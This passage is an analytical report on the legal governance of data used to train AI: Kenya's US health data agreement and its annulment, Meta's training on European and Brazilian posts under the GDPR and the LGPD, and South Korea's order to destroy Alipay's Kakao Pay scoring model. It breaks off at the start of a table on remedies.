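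Both sides argued that they were trying to prevent irreversible harm. The government cited the deaths of patients, and COFEK cited the loss of control over data once it left Kenya. The appeal judges had good reason to put treatment first, because interrupting it could kill people within months, while misuse of the data was still hypothetical. But they faced this choice only because the two governments had tied the supply of medicines to data sharing.

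### A ruling on procedure

On 8 December 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi decided both petitions together and declared the framework and the data agreement void with immediate effect. She based the decision on Article 10 of the constitution, which covers public participation, transparency and accountability. In *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya-USA Health Cooperation Framework … Unconstitutional* (2026), KELIN, a Kenyan legal group working on health and HIV, attributes the decision on both documents to the process that led to their signing. KELIN's director had criticised the deal.

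On this account, the judgment rested on public participation and the other Article 10 values, not on privacy. The Associated Press report on ABC News mentions the failure of public participation, then adds that Nyaundi also found that the data sharing agreement violated the constitution. The report doesn't give a reason for that finding. Nyaundi may have applied the same ground to the second document or made a separate finding on privacy, which Omtatah had raised, but nothing published on the day of the ruling confirms a privacy finding.

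The signed framework states that it is not an international agreement and creates no rights or obligations under any law. Nyaundi agreed that it was not a treaty but held that it was a binding bilateral agreement despite this wording, and that the executive could not commit Kenyans to it without meaningful public participation.

The attorney general and Kenya's data protection regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, asked the judge to suspend the ruling for 30 days, and she refused.

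If the lack of public participation was the only ground for the ruling, the government could publish a draft, hold hearings and sign the same clauses again. The ruling would then let the public comment before the next deal, but it would not limit what data the state may share or what AI models anyone may train on it.

### What Kenyan law already required

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 treats health data as sensitive personal data. Organisations must collect it for a specific purpose, keep no more than they need, and send it abroad only with adequate safeguards or the patient's consent. Regulations under the act also require organisations to store or process data from primary and secondary health care on servers in Kenya, unless a reciprocal agreement is in place. The stricter Digital Health Act of 2023 classes health data as a strategic national asset, requires storage in Kenya and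 allows transfers abroad only in prescribed cases, such as a patient travelling for treatment.

Munga and Mosero conclude that routine sharing with a foreign government appears to fall outside those cases. Mosero is a former deputy data commissioner who contributed to the Digital Health Act. The government responds that both acts govern the agreement under its own terms, and that the acts protect patients, whom totals do not identify. Medical Services Principal Secretary Ouma Oluga also said the Data Commissioner had approved the deal before it was signed. It is unclear from reports of the judgment which side was right.

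The commissioner's office has used the Data Protection Act against foreign organisations before. Worldcoin, a project linked to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scanned the eyes of around 300,000 Kenyans for a digital identity scheme. Regulators suspended it in 2023, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data.

### The text Kenya negotiated

The United States had asked for much more than it got. The Standard's *How Ruto-Trump health deal risks patient data* describes a draft that would have given American officials real-time access for 25 years and let them extract individual records, data models and analytical outputs from the national data warehouse, electronic medical records and other systems.

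The final agreement runs for seven years and mainly covers totals from dashboards and reporting tools. Kenya also declined to sign a separate agreement on sharing biological specimens, which companies can use to develop vaccines. *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* (Jerving, 2025) quotes Oluga's account of the reply: "Wait a minute, we will not do it."

Oluga defended the deal in an interview reported by Kahenda (2025), in *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal*. He said the United States would have to request data and state its purpose, and that Kenya's Digital Health Agency and the Data Commissioner would then both have to approve the request. He argued that the Americans needed data to account to Congress for the money, and that a five-year deal protected Kenya from another sudden stop in funding like the one earlier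 in 2025. Susan Burns, the senior US diplomat in Nairobi, gave the number of people on HIV drugs as an example of what Kenya would share, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *No Personal Patient Data Will Be Shared* (2025).

### Sovereignty and ownership

The data agreement's sovereignty clause recognises Kenya's authority over its health data, and Kenya undertakes to supply data only in line with its own laws. Before releasing any data, officials could use the double approval that Oluga described to refuse a request for data to train a model, or attach conditions to it. But the agreement also provides for dashboards and login credentials, and someone who can log in may not need to make a new request each time. Once a model had been trained, Kenya could withhold only future data.

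Under the ownership clause, the Kenyan government remains the sole owner of the data and keeps the intellectual property. Genga considers this a win for Kenya. But Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026) argue in *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* that ownership without effective control may be only symbolic, because Kenya has no clear way to stop misuse, ensure deletion or regulate the merging of its data into other datasets. Two of the three work for KELIN.

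Kenya's ownership of the data probably does not extend to the weights of a model trained on it, because someone else computed them. Genga also finds that the agreement has no rule on data derived from the shared data. Such a rule could have extended Kenya's ownership to models, or at least required Kenya's consent before anyone reused them.

Kenya would have a better claim to a model built inside its own systems. Maleche and colleagues describe the clause as covering intellectual property in the "covered data systems", which the two governments were to list together. If TaifaCare were on the list, a diagnostic tool trained as part of it might belong to Kenya too. Under the framework, the two governments would settle intellectual property in joint products case by case, and each would need the other's written consent to use it. Neither provision would cover a model that an American agency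 or contractor trained alone on exported figures.

The agreement also requires publications that use the data to have Kenyan co-authors and official approval, according to People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement* (2025). Releasing a model's weights is arguably publication, but a developer could just as easily argue that it is not.

### Aggregated data only

Officials described the shared data as both "de-identified" and "aggregated", which are different protections. De-identified data still has a row for each patient, with the name and other direct identifiers removed. Aggregated data contains only totals, such as the framework's 2025 baseline of 1,299,672 people on HIV treatment.

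Munga and Mosero warn that linking health datasets with other sources, or using AI, can often re-identify the people in them. They cite studies that matched supposedly de-identified hospital and insurance records to named individuals. These studies used individual records, so they are weaker evidence that people can be re-identified from aggregate totals.

Totals can still reveal information about individuals when the groups are small. Suppose a dashboard shows new HIV diagnoses by clinic, month, sex and age, and lists one teenage girl at a rural clinic in March. A neighbour who saw her go there could work out her diagnosis. Subtracting one month's total from the next can reveal the same thing. Statisticians reduce this risk by withholding small counts or adding random error. The risk therefore depends more on how detailed the dashboards are than on whether the data is described as "aggregated".

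Aggregation limits what a developer could learn from the data. A developer cannot use national totals to train a model that reads chest X-rays or predicts one patient's response to a drug. Monthly figures for thousands of clinics could train a useful model for forecasting malaria outbreaks or drug shortages, which is much less intrusive. If Kenya shared only totals, the aggregation clause would protect patients from AI training better than the ownership clause does.

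But the clause commits Kenya to withhold individual-level and personally identifiable information only "to the maximum extent practical", as Maleche and colleagues note. The framework also lets the US government audit results in up to 5 percent of health facilities. Kenya intends to provide "any information needed" for these audits, subject to Kenyan law and the Data Commissioner's agreement. Auditors often need to see records to check a total. The two governments also intended to keep sharing pathogen data, including genetic sequences. Viral sequences can be valuable for training models that help design vaccines, though they are neither totals nor patient records.

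### Permitted purposes and Kenyan law

Under the data agreement, the United States may use the data only for the activities and metrics in the framework. Critics disagree about how strong this limit is. Maleche and colleagues read it as an express ban on any other use, but say Kenya may be unable to check compliance. Munga and Mosero find no binding restriction on secondary use, and say the data could be used to train biomedical AI models without Kenya's knowledge. The wording quoted in Kenyan newspapers supports Maleche and colleagues' view that the agreement prohibits other uses.

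The limit would not stop all training, because the framework's activities include AI for surveillance, forecasting and clinical care. A contractor that trained a malaria forecaster on Kenyan figures could argue that it had stayed within the permitted purpose. The framework's confidentiality paragraph bars both governments from using exchanged information for other purposes or passing it to third parties without consent, but the ban on passing it on exempts contractors' support staff. It is unclear whether the forecaster's weights count as exchanged information. If they don't, the contractor could adapt the model for other countries and sell it.

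Where Kenyan and American law conflict, Kenyan law prevails. Genga welcomes this because the United States has no comparable general data protection law. However, she points out that Kenya has no AI law regulating derived data. The Data Protection Act's rules on personal data therefore take precedence, but Kenya's position on a model built from aggregate data changes little.

Enforcement is the bigger problem. The Kenyan court could order Worldcoin to delete eye scans because Worldcoin is a private organisation, but the framework sends disagreements between the two governments to diplomatic channels and preserves their legal immunities. According to Xinhua, COFEK told the court that Kenyan judges and regulators would have no power to recall, restrict or oversee the use of data abroad. Kenya has no court in which to hold the United States to the agreement's promises about storage, disposal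 and notice of breaches.

Even full compliance with the disposal clause would remove only the files. No reported clause requires anyone to delete or retrain a model, although South Korea's regulator has ordered the destruction of one. The High Court's ruling in December ended the agreement, but it did not undo any training on data Kenya may have shared after May 2026, when the appeal judges let the deal go ahead.

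### Leaving the agreement and sharing the benefits

The data agreement was to outlast the funding by two years, which Oluga said the governments needed for audit and accountability. Either government could leave the framework with six months' notice, but Kenyans.co.ke's *List of Conditions U.S. Must Meet in New Health Deal with Kenya* reports that ending or amending the data agreement required written consent from both, and presents this as a safeguard for Kenyan oversight. Critics quoted in Citizen Digital's *US-Kenya health deal* (2025) saw it as a limit on Kenya's sovereignty. They have the better argument, since a state that needs the other side's permission to leave has given up some control. However, Kenya kept the right to restrict or stop data sharing if the United States cut its funding.

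The agreement leaves any benefits from the data to later negotiations. Munga and Mosero fear that Kenya would then bargain from a weak position, especially if it urgently needed money, and might end up supplying data for vaccines, diagnostics and software that others owned. Kenya had already secured a large benefit, medicines and salaries, but this was in exchange for access and would not have grown if a company had built something valuable from the data.

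### What other African governments accepted

By March 2026, 22 African countries had signed similar deals with the United States. Under the American template, countries would share data and specimens for 25 years, although the health funding lasted five years at most. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, compared nine signed deals with the template in *"America First" Global Health Agreements* and found that most governments with available data agreements had shortened the term to five, seven or ten years. Most also kept the provision that failure to share could end the funding, but two secured wording that made termination a last resort.

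Other countries objected more publicly. Zimbabwe rejected its deal over data sharing. Zambia held out for months, reportedly because it did not want to share data for up to 25 years in return for five years of aid, and signed on 8 October 2026. When Senegal signed in March, the United States said in its press release that the deal gave it no access to private patient data and that Senegalese law still governed data protection. Munga and Mosero see this as a sign that Washington was adjusting its approach after Kenya's lawsuits.

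Kenya also seems to have benefited from refusing to share specimens. Emily Bass, in *Full Text of America First Global Health Strategy Specimen Sharing Agreement*, reports that the model agreement gave partner countries no right to data, specimens or co-authorship in return. If a product came mainly from a country's specimens, the United States would prioritize that country's request for it, but only if funds were available.

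Each government negotiated alone, and several finished before Africa CDC had a validated draft of its continental framework on health data. They also had little chance to learn from one another. The State Department has published the main text of several deals and some of the specimen agreements, but none of the data sharing agreements, according to Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*. Kenya's data sharing agreement is public because the country's health minister released it four days after the signing, under pressure from critics.

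## Meta's use of European and Brazilian posts for training

The Kenyan government negotiated over health data on its patients' behalf, whereas data protection law in the European Union and Brazil gives most of the power over personal data to the person it describes. In June 2024, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was preparing to train its AI models on posts that adults in the European Union and Brazil had made public. Regulators in both places delayed the plan, and Meta went ahead after adding notices and an easier way to opt out.

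### Pause and restart in Europe

Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission supervises the company for the whole EU and consults the other national regulators. Meta told the commission about its plan in March 2024 and announced on 10 June that training would begin on 26 June. The commission and consumer groups raised concerns, and Meta postponed the start without waiting for a formal order.

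The Irish commission then asked for a common view from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators agree on how to apply the GDPR. That December, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board accepted that a company may rely on legitimate interests to train a model if it passes a three-part test. It left the regulator concerned to decide each case.

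Meta took a revised plan back to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The commission collected comments from other regulators and made recommendations, and Meta added a right to object and measures to remove identifying details from the data. The commission did not forbid the training, but it told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether the safeguards worked. In April 2025 Meta announced that training would start on 27 May. It would use public comments, reviews, photos, videos and audio, going back to when each account was created.

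On 12 May the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia (Verbraucherzentrale NRW) asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction against Meta. The court refused it on 23 May, a decision the law firm Freshfields (2025) called convincing. The association has published the judgment, which explains in detail how the judges applied the GDPR to training on social media posts. No further appeal was possible, according to another law firm, Loschelder (2025). But because these were urgent proceedings, the judges examined the law only summarily, Meta had to show only that its facts were more likely than not, and the court could not refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

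Hamburg's data protection commissioner had opened his own proceedings to keep German users' data out of the training for at least three months (Taylor Wessing, 2025). At the Cologne hearing, however, he agreed with much of Meta's legal case, and he dropped the proceedings after the judgment. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig dismissed a Dutch foundation's application against the same training because it found the matter was not urgent.

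### The three-part test and an old post

Suppose that in 2016 Anna, a woman in Cologne, posted publicly on Facebook that she was driving her neighbour Karl to chemotherapy, and gave his full name. Meta has to pass the test for both Anna and Karl, even though Karl has never had a Meta account.

The developer must first have a legitimate interest, which has to be lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. Commercial interests count, and the EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example. Meta told the Cologne court that it wanted an assistant that could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday and draft text, adapted to regional customs. The court accepted this as a legitimate interest. Almost any serious developer would pass this step, which does not depend on anything about Anna or Karl.

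The processing must also be necessary, meaning that Meta could not reach the same goal in a less intrusive way. The consumer association suggested that Meta train on anonymised or synthetic data, or only on people's conversations with its assistant. It also argued that Meta should have to justify every item in the dataset. The judges found no sufficiently reliable alternative and refused to set requirements that no developer could meet. They accepted that Meta depended on large amounts of data and probably needed these posts specifically to adapt the model to the region.

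The test looks different when applied to Karl's name instead of the whole dataset, because Meta does not need his name to learn how people in Cologne write. The EDPB suggests replacing real names and email addresses with invented ones when the content of the data does not matter. Meta took steps to de-identify the posts, but both sides accepted that these did not make the data fully anonymous. If the software removed Karl's name but left the street, the illness and the name of the friend who drove him, people who know Anna could still recognise him.

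Finally, the company's interest must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses. Much depends on what those people could reasonably expect when the company collected their data. According to the EDPB, a statement in a privacy policy is not enough to establish this. Regulators should also consider whether the post was public, what relationship the person had with the company and whether the person knew the data was online.

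The Cologne judges held that users could expect AI training only for posts from 26 June 2024 onward, the start date in Meta's original announcement. They observed that for a long time most users had not known what AI training was, and that a new general-purpose model went well beyond the product improvements people might have expected. The Hamburg commissioner would have set the date at 27 May 2025. So Anna could not have expected this use of her 2016 post, and Karl had even less reason to expect it.

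Meta won anyway. The judges reasoned that Anna's interests did not outweigh the company's, since she could still object or make her posts private. They acknowledged that Karl could not prevent the use of his data, but considered the intrusion fairly small because anyone could already find the post with a search engine, and a detail that appears only once will probably get lost among the rest of the training data.

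The argument about rare details is weaker than it sounds. In 2021 research cited by the EDPB, Carlini and colleagues extracted names and contact details from the language model GPT-2, including some that had appeared in only one training document. Models don't reproduce most details mentioned only once, and developers have since become better at preventing such leaks, so the judges may have been right about the average post. But Karl would still bear the remaining risk without having been asked or told.

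The judges also gave weight to the EU's ambition, stated in the preamble to its AI Act, to lead the world in trustworthy AI. This is a little odd as a point in favour of an American company whose aims the court described as mainly commercial.

### Karl's illness

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data such as Karl's diagnosis. A company cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to use such data and needs one of a short list of exceptions. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. It would apply if Anna had written about her own cancer, but the Cologne judges accepted that she could not waive Karl's protection.

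The Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in another case about Meta, that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. Read literally, this would make most large training sets unlawful in Europe, because almost any large collection of posts mentions somebody's illness or faith. The EDPB cited the ruling but did not address the issue in its opinion.

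The Cologne court avoided this result by comparing AI training to search engines. In 2019 the Court of Justice had held that a search engine has to apply the ban on processing sensitive data only once someone asks it to remove a search result. The Cologne judges extended this to AI training that does not deliberately seek out sensitive data, so Meta would have to act only after Karl asked it to take his details out of the post or the training set. They added that EU legislators knew about mass training when they wrote the AI Act and created no special permission for it, so they must have thought it lawful.

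This is the least secure part of the judgment, and the court left open whether the case should go to the Court of Justice in full proceedings. A search engine can remove a link on request, but a developer cannot easily remove a person's data from a trained model. Legislators may also have been silent because they had left the problem to the GDPR. The European Commission has since proposed an explicit exception for sensitive data that remains in training sets, which suggests it did not consider the matter settled.

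### How the opt-out worked

Meta told users about the training through notices in its apps and an email campaign, and gave them about six weeks to respond. Facebook users could make all their old posts non-public with one setting, and Instagram users could make their whole account private. Either step kept the posts out of the training set but made the person harder to find, which would be a serious drawback for a musician or a small shop. Users who wanted to stay visible could fill in an online objection form instead.

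The GDPR's right to object is narrower than this, because people have to give grounds relating to their particular situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. The EDPB lists an unconditional opt-out before training begins among the voluntary safeguards that can tip the balance in a company's favour. It also recommends leaving time between collecting the data and using it. Meta gave Anna more than the GDPR guaranteed her because it needed a strong opt-out to defend its legal basis.

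The opt-out had several gaps:

- Karl was protected only if Anna acted, whether or not he used Meta's services himself.
- Schools, kindergartens, companies and fan pages could not object, so their public posts went into the training set unless they took them offline or made them private.
- Meta excluded the accounts of minors, but the judges recognised that photographs of children could enter through the accounts of adults and institutions.
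- An objection after the deadline could not take the posts out of a model that Meta had already trained.

Meta told the judges that it would leave such posts out of future training, so that the information would gradually fade from its models. The court acknowledged that this seriously weakened the right to erasure but considered that it reduced the danger of irreversible harm. The information may fade from later models, but excluding the posts does not change the existing weights, or any copies other people hold if Meta publishes those weights, as it did with earlier Llama models.

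The number of Europeans who objected does not seem to be public. The consumer association reported cases in which the form had not worked, and Meta submitted a sworn statement that it generally did. Before the deadline had passed, the judges concluded that the opt-out would probably be effective in practice, meaning that a user who wanted to object could do so. A low number of objections could mean that most people did not mind or that they had not read the email, and Meta's figures would look the same in either case.

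### Whether the weights are personal data

The GDPR applies to a finished model only if the model contains personal data. The EDPB asked regulators to decide this case by case, rejecting as a general rule some developers' argument that weights are just statistics and never contain personal data. A model is anonymous if the likelihood of anyone extracting information about people in the training data, or obtaining it through ordinary questions, is insignificant, given the means somebody might reasonably use. The developer has to document this, for instance with the results of simulated attacks. Regulators may demand more testing for a model that is open to everyone than for one that only employees can use.

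Some models clearly do not count as anonymous under the GDPR. The EDPB's example is a generative model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice. By that reasoning, the GDPR could apply to synthetic voices like those Meta built from Indigenous readings of the New Testament, if European law covered the readers. It would protect the individual readers, but not the other people who speak their language.

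If a company has trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine it, restrict the processing or order it to erase the data concerned. If that is not enough, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate. The regulator may take into account that the company could retrain the model instead. A business that uses someone else's model should also check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement.

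If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and that the unlawful training should not affect its later use. A regulator could still take action over the training. The EDPB's position follows from the purpose of the law, which protects people from the use of information about them, and an anonymous model holds none. But a person's power over a model therefore weakens as the developer gets better at preventing leaks. Anna might object to helping build Meta's assistant at all, however well it protected her information, but once the model is anonymous, the GDPR gives her little control over it.

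### Brazil's suspension

Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, resembles the GDPR and also includes legitimate interests among its legal bases. Meta changed its Brazilian privacy policy in June 2024 to allow training on public posts. On 2 July the national data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered the company to suspend that part of the policy and stop the training, or be fined 50,000 reais a day.

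The authority gave four preliminary reasons. Meta had relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, which Brazilian law does not allow for sensitive data, and the posts probably included such data. It had also not given users clear enough information, had made objecting needlessly difficult, and had not properly protected the data of children and teenagers.

The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta submitted a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users by email and in its apps, explain the training more clearly and simplify the objection form. It also had to let people without accounts object, and could not use the data of under-18s until the authority finished its investigation.

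Brazil's order applied to everyone at once, including people who had never heard of Meta's plan, and nobody had to fill in a form while it was in force. It was much more forceful than the Irish commission's handling of the case, yet Meta resumed its plan after about eight weeks in Brazil and eleven months in Europe. The European delay was longer mainly because the Irish commission consulted all its counterparts before Meta tried again. A regulator's formal powers are therefore a poor guide to how long it can delay a large company.

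The European and Brazilian regulators reached similar arrangements, under which Meta can train on a person's posts unless that person objects. The complaint about sensitive data from the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, was as serious as the one raised in Cologne. A better objection form does not resolve it, because an opt-out cannot create a legal basis that the statute excludes. The ANPD allowed the training before that question was settled.

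In principle, someone in Karl's position was better off in Brazil, because he could object himself. He would still have to learn that Meta was training a model and suspect that somebody had written about him. Meta would then have to distinguish posts about him from posts about other people with the same name, so Karl might have to give the company more information about himself to get it to ignore what it already had.

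### The Digital Omnibus

The Cologne ruling binds only the parties to that case, so another court could decide differently. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed settling the legal basis in the GDPR itself, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data and AI. A new Article 88c would state that companies can develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, the proposed safeguards are data minimisation, greater transparency and an unconditional right to object.

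The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, at first refused. Agence Europe (2026) reported in April that their latest compromise text explicitly opposed the new article. The EU's own data protection bodies had been less strict, supporting the idea in February on condition that there were safeguards. By June the Council's draft had moved much of the reform into guidance and recitals, a change criticized in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, influence how courts read the law but are not binding as its articles are.

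After a draft by the Irish presidency leaked in September, the Council reversed itself on 21 October 2026, when the member states agreed on a position that restores the rule as Article 88 bis. In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) summarises the rule as allowing companies to process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data.

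None of this is law yet. Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027, and then it has to negotiate with the Council and the Commission. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which campaigned against Meta's plan from the start, describes the change as already "passed" in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"*, but the member states have only agreed on a negotiating position.

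Companies mainly want certainty. In the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), published by the Hungarian technology association IVSZ, industry groups argued that a recital would let each country interpret the law differently. They said long and uncertain assessments discourage small firms, particularly in Central and Eastern Europe, from building AI products in the EU. They also wanted to remove a caveat in the Commission's text that gives priority to consent requirements in other laws.

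Opponents see the rule as blanket permission. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, warned in *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (The Irish Times, 2026) that everything people had ever typed into a digital system would become "fair game for AI corporations". In its comment on the leaked draft, noyb accused the Irish presidency of putting AI companies' profits ahead of fundamental rights.

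Some lawyers think both sides exaggerate. Developers can already rely on legitimate interests, and the balance in each case would remain decisive, according to beck-live's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The wording of Article 88 bis supports this, since it refers back to the legal basis that contains the balancing test. But the article's influence on judges may matter more than its wording. The Cologne judges gave Meta's interest extra weight because of one aspiration in the AI Act's preamble, and an article written specifically for AI training would probably carry more weight. That could decide a case like Karl's if the balance were close.

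The Commission's version would also have improved Anna's position by making the unconditional opt-out that Meta offered voluntarily a legal duty. The law firm Osborne Clarke doubts that companies could honour such a right. It argues that once an AI assistant is as ordinary at work as email, an employer cannot keep one objecting employee's data out of it. This is a fair worry about daily office use, but it is less persuasive for training, where a developer can filter the dataset beforehand, as Meta did.

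### Would consent have given more control?

Under Meta's opt-out system, users who ignored the email were included in the dataset, whereas a consent requirement would have excluded them. The choice between the two systems made little difference for people who read the notice and had an opinion. Everyone else was probably the majority, so the default largely determined how much data Meta could use.

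If Anna names Karl in a Facebook post, she cannot consent to AI training on his behalf. Under a strict consent rule, Meta would have had to find Karl and ask him, or remove every post that named someone other than its author. The Cologne judges thought it would often be hardly possible to obtain everyone's consent with reasonable effort, so a strict rule would have kept Karl's information, along with a large part of Facebook, out of the model. A looser rule requiring only Anna's consent would have let Meta train on her post without asking Karl.

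In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) of Hugging Face make a more general case against relying on individual consent for AI. They grant that a person can agree to their data being used for training, but argue that nobody can meaningfully agree to everything a generative model might later produce from it.

The paper calls one difficulty the scope problem. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and informed, but a generative model's possible outputs are almost endless. A voice actor who agrees to have recordings used for audiobooks may later hear a synthetic copy of that voice endorse a politician. Developers also scrape much of their training data without asking for consent. The paper mentions partial remedies. Developers can document where data came from and which uses are allowed, and American actors' unions have negotiated deals that let performers accept or refuse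 particular uses of a synthetic voice. Differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's data has much effect on the result, limits what a model can reveal about any individual.

These remedies work better for a voice actor than for Anna. The actor's contract can list permitted uses because there is one buyer and a recognisable product. Nobody will negotiate with Anna over one post, and the post has almost no traceable effect on the output. But her risk is also smaller. For ordinary text, whether the model can reveal facts about her may matter more than whether she specifically consented to every output.

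The temporality problem concerns withdrawal of consent, which the GDPR requires to be as easy as giving it. Data is difficult to remove from trained weights, later versions of a model may inherit what it learned, and its outputs can become training data for other models. With a method called SISA, the developer divides the data into portions, trains a separate component on each and combines their results, so removing a record requires retraining only the component that learned from it. The French data protection authority recommends that developers who still have the training data retrain periodically to carry out erasure requests, where this is not disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that either approach is practical for very large models, and neither can recall text or images that people have already shared.

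The objection applies equally to an opt-out, as Meta's promise of gradual fading shows. Requiring consent would have made people's first decision more deliberate, but someone who changed their mind in 2027 would still face a model already trained on their posts. A law that set a retraining date and required the company to honour all withdrawals received by then would help people who withdraw more than a change of legal basis would.

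Pistilli and Trevelin's third objection, the autonomy trap, is that consent can reduce a person's later freedom. Someone who shares their financial history may help build a system that later refuses them a loan, and people may encounter synthetic versions of themselves that they cannot control. These harms are a good reason to regulate lending decisions and imitations directly. They are less convincing as an argument against asking for consent, because the same system could refuse the loan if the company had taken the data without permission.

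One possible reply is the philosopher Catherine Flick's proposal to treat informed consent as a waiver of normative expectations. On this view, people can expect everyone to respect certain standards, and consent suspends only one of them for a stated purpose. The law would set limits that hold even after a person clicks "I agree", and the company could not use that click to justify anything beyond the stated purpose. Meta might, for example, have to remove the names of people without accounts and keep children's photographs out of its training data, whatever Anna had chosen.

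A dominant company can also obtain consent that means very little. In 2019 Germany's competition authority found that Facebook had abused its market position by making people accept extensive data collection as a condition of using the service. Under a consent rule, Meta could probably have collected millions of consents with a well-designed prompt, while a small developer without users would have had nobody to ask. The rule might then have strengthened the companies that already hold the most data.

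The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to get a user's consent before combining personal data from different services. The consumer association argued in Cologne that Meta broke this rule by putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set. The judges disagreed because they read the rule as covering only the deliberate linking of data about the same person, which Meta had not done.

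## South Korea's order to destroy a model

On 22 January 2025, South Korea's data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored users of Kakao Pay, a Korean mobile wallet. It did so because Kakao Pay had sent the underlying data abroad without consent. In the European and Brazilian disputes over Meta's plans, no regulator ordered the company to erase a trained model.

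### Forty million users and one score

When customers pay Apple's App Store through a wallet such as Kakao Pay, Apple can charge for each purchase separately or combine several into one bill. If it combines them, the wallet may be empty by the time it charges. Apple therefore used a "non-sufficient funds" (NSF) score, which indicates whether a customer is likely to have enough money. Alipay, which Apple hired to connect payment methods to its services, built the model and calculated the scores.

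Kakao Pay sent user data to Alipay in two stages (PIPC, 2025). Between April and July 2018, it sent data on all of its roughly 16 million users three times so that Alipay could build the model. The 24 types of data included hashed phone numbers and email addresses, the date each person joined, their balance, and how often they had topped up, paid or sent money in the past seven days. From 27 June 2019 to 21 May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day, which Alipay used to produce scores and update the model. The transfers affected about 40 million people in total, equivalent to roughly three quarters of South Korea's population.

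Most of the users whose data Kakao Pay sent to Alipay did not need a score. The data covered Android users too, although iPhone users made up less than 20 percent of the total. No other Korean payment method linked to Apple accounts used Alipay's scoring system.

Hashing gave these people limited protection. It turns a phone number into a string of characters that nobody can directly reverse, but the same number always produces the same string. A Korean mobile number has only eight digits after the standard prefix, so a computer can hash all 100 million possibilities in seconds and find the match, unless the sender has mixed in a secret value.

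PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won ($4.16 million), or about ten US cents per user. Apple had to pay 2.4 billion won, plus a small additional fine, because it had not told users that Alipay was processing their data abroad. Apple's privacy policy named another contractor but not Alipay. PIPC did not fine Alipay but ordered it to destroy the model, saying this would address the root cause of the violations.

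The order shows that a regulator can apply a transfer rule to a model by treating the model as a product of the illegal transfer. PIPC did not rely on a finding that the weights contained personal data. In the European approach, by contrast, the GDPR stops applying to a model's operation once the developer has made the model truly anonymous.

### Appeals and compliance

Kakao Pay sued to overturn its own fine and corrective order. The outcome depended on whether it had outsourced work to Alipay or provided data to a third party. Korean law generally requires separate consent for providing data to a third party abroad, but a company that outsources processing abroad can disclose this in its privacy policy instead. Kakao Pay argued that Alipay was its contractor and that the transfers were necessary for the service.

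The Seoul Administrative Court rejected this on 11 June 2026. It reasoned that because Alipay was Apple's contractor, Kakao Pay had in effect provided the data to Apple, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*. Users had agreed to the use of their data for identification, authentication and billing. Sung (2026) reports in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* that the judges held that this did not cover the scores and that the process had nullified people's right to control their information.

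The judges also regarded the 24 types of data and the resulting score as substantially the same information, according to 박 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인]카카오페이 판결 후폭풍…금융권 위수탁 관행 흔들린다*. A company therefore cannot avoid the consent requirement by having a contractor process the data and passing on only the result. This would matter for many AI services, which give clients predictions without showing them the underlying records.

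Kakao Pay appealed on 24 June, arguing that the law on outsourcing needed clarification (손, 2026, *카카오페이 "알리페이 제공은 업무 위탁"…과징금 59억 판결에 항소*). The appeal seems to have been undecided as of early December. Meanwhile, South Korea's financial regulator fined the company about 13 billion won over the same transfers, more than twice PIPC's fine, under a separate law on credit information. By July the police were also investigating, according to *Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized* (Kang, 2026).

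It is much less clear whether Alipay destroyed the model. Kakao Pay's lawsuit concerned only its own sanctions, and there is no public record of Alipay either contesting its order or complying with it. PIPC announced in December 2025 that organisations had carried out, or submitted plans to carry out, 103 of the 108 measures due in the first half of that year (Asia Business Daily, *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements*, 2025). For the second half, the figure was 211 of 222 (MLex, *South Korea privacy regulator says follow-up checks show 95% implementation rate*, 2026). Neither report mentions Alipay, and because the totals include plans, even a high compliance rate would not prove that it had erased anything.

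### Deletion, retraining and unlearning

Suppose Alipay's model was a simple formula that multiplied a person's balance, recent payments and other details by weights and added up the results. Alipay would have chosen the weights to fit the records of 16 million people. If it then erased those records, the formula could still score new customers. Larger models also keep working after their training data is erased.

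There are four things a regulator could ask a developer to do.

| Remedy | What the developer does | Effect on the model | How a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
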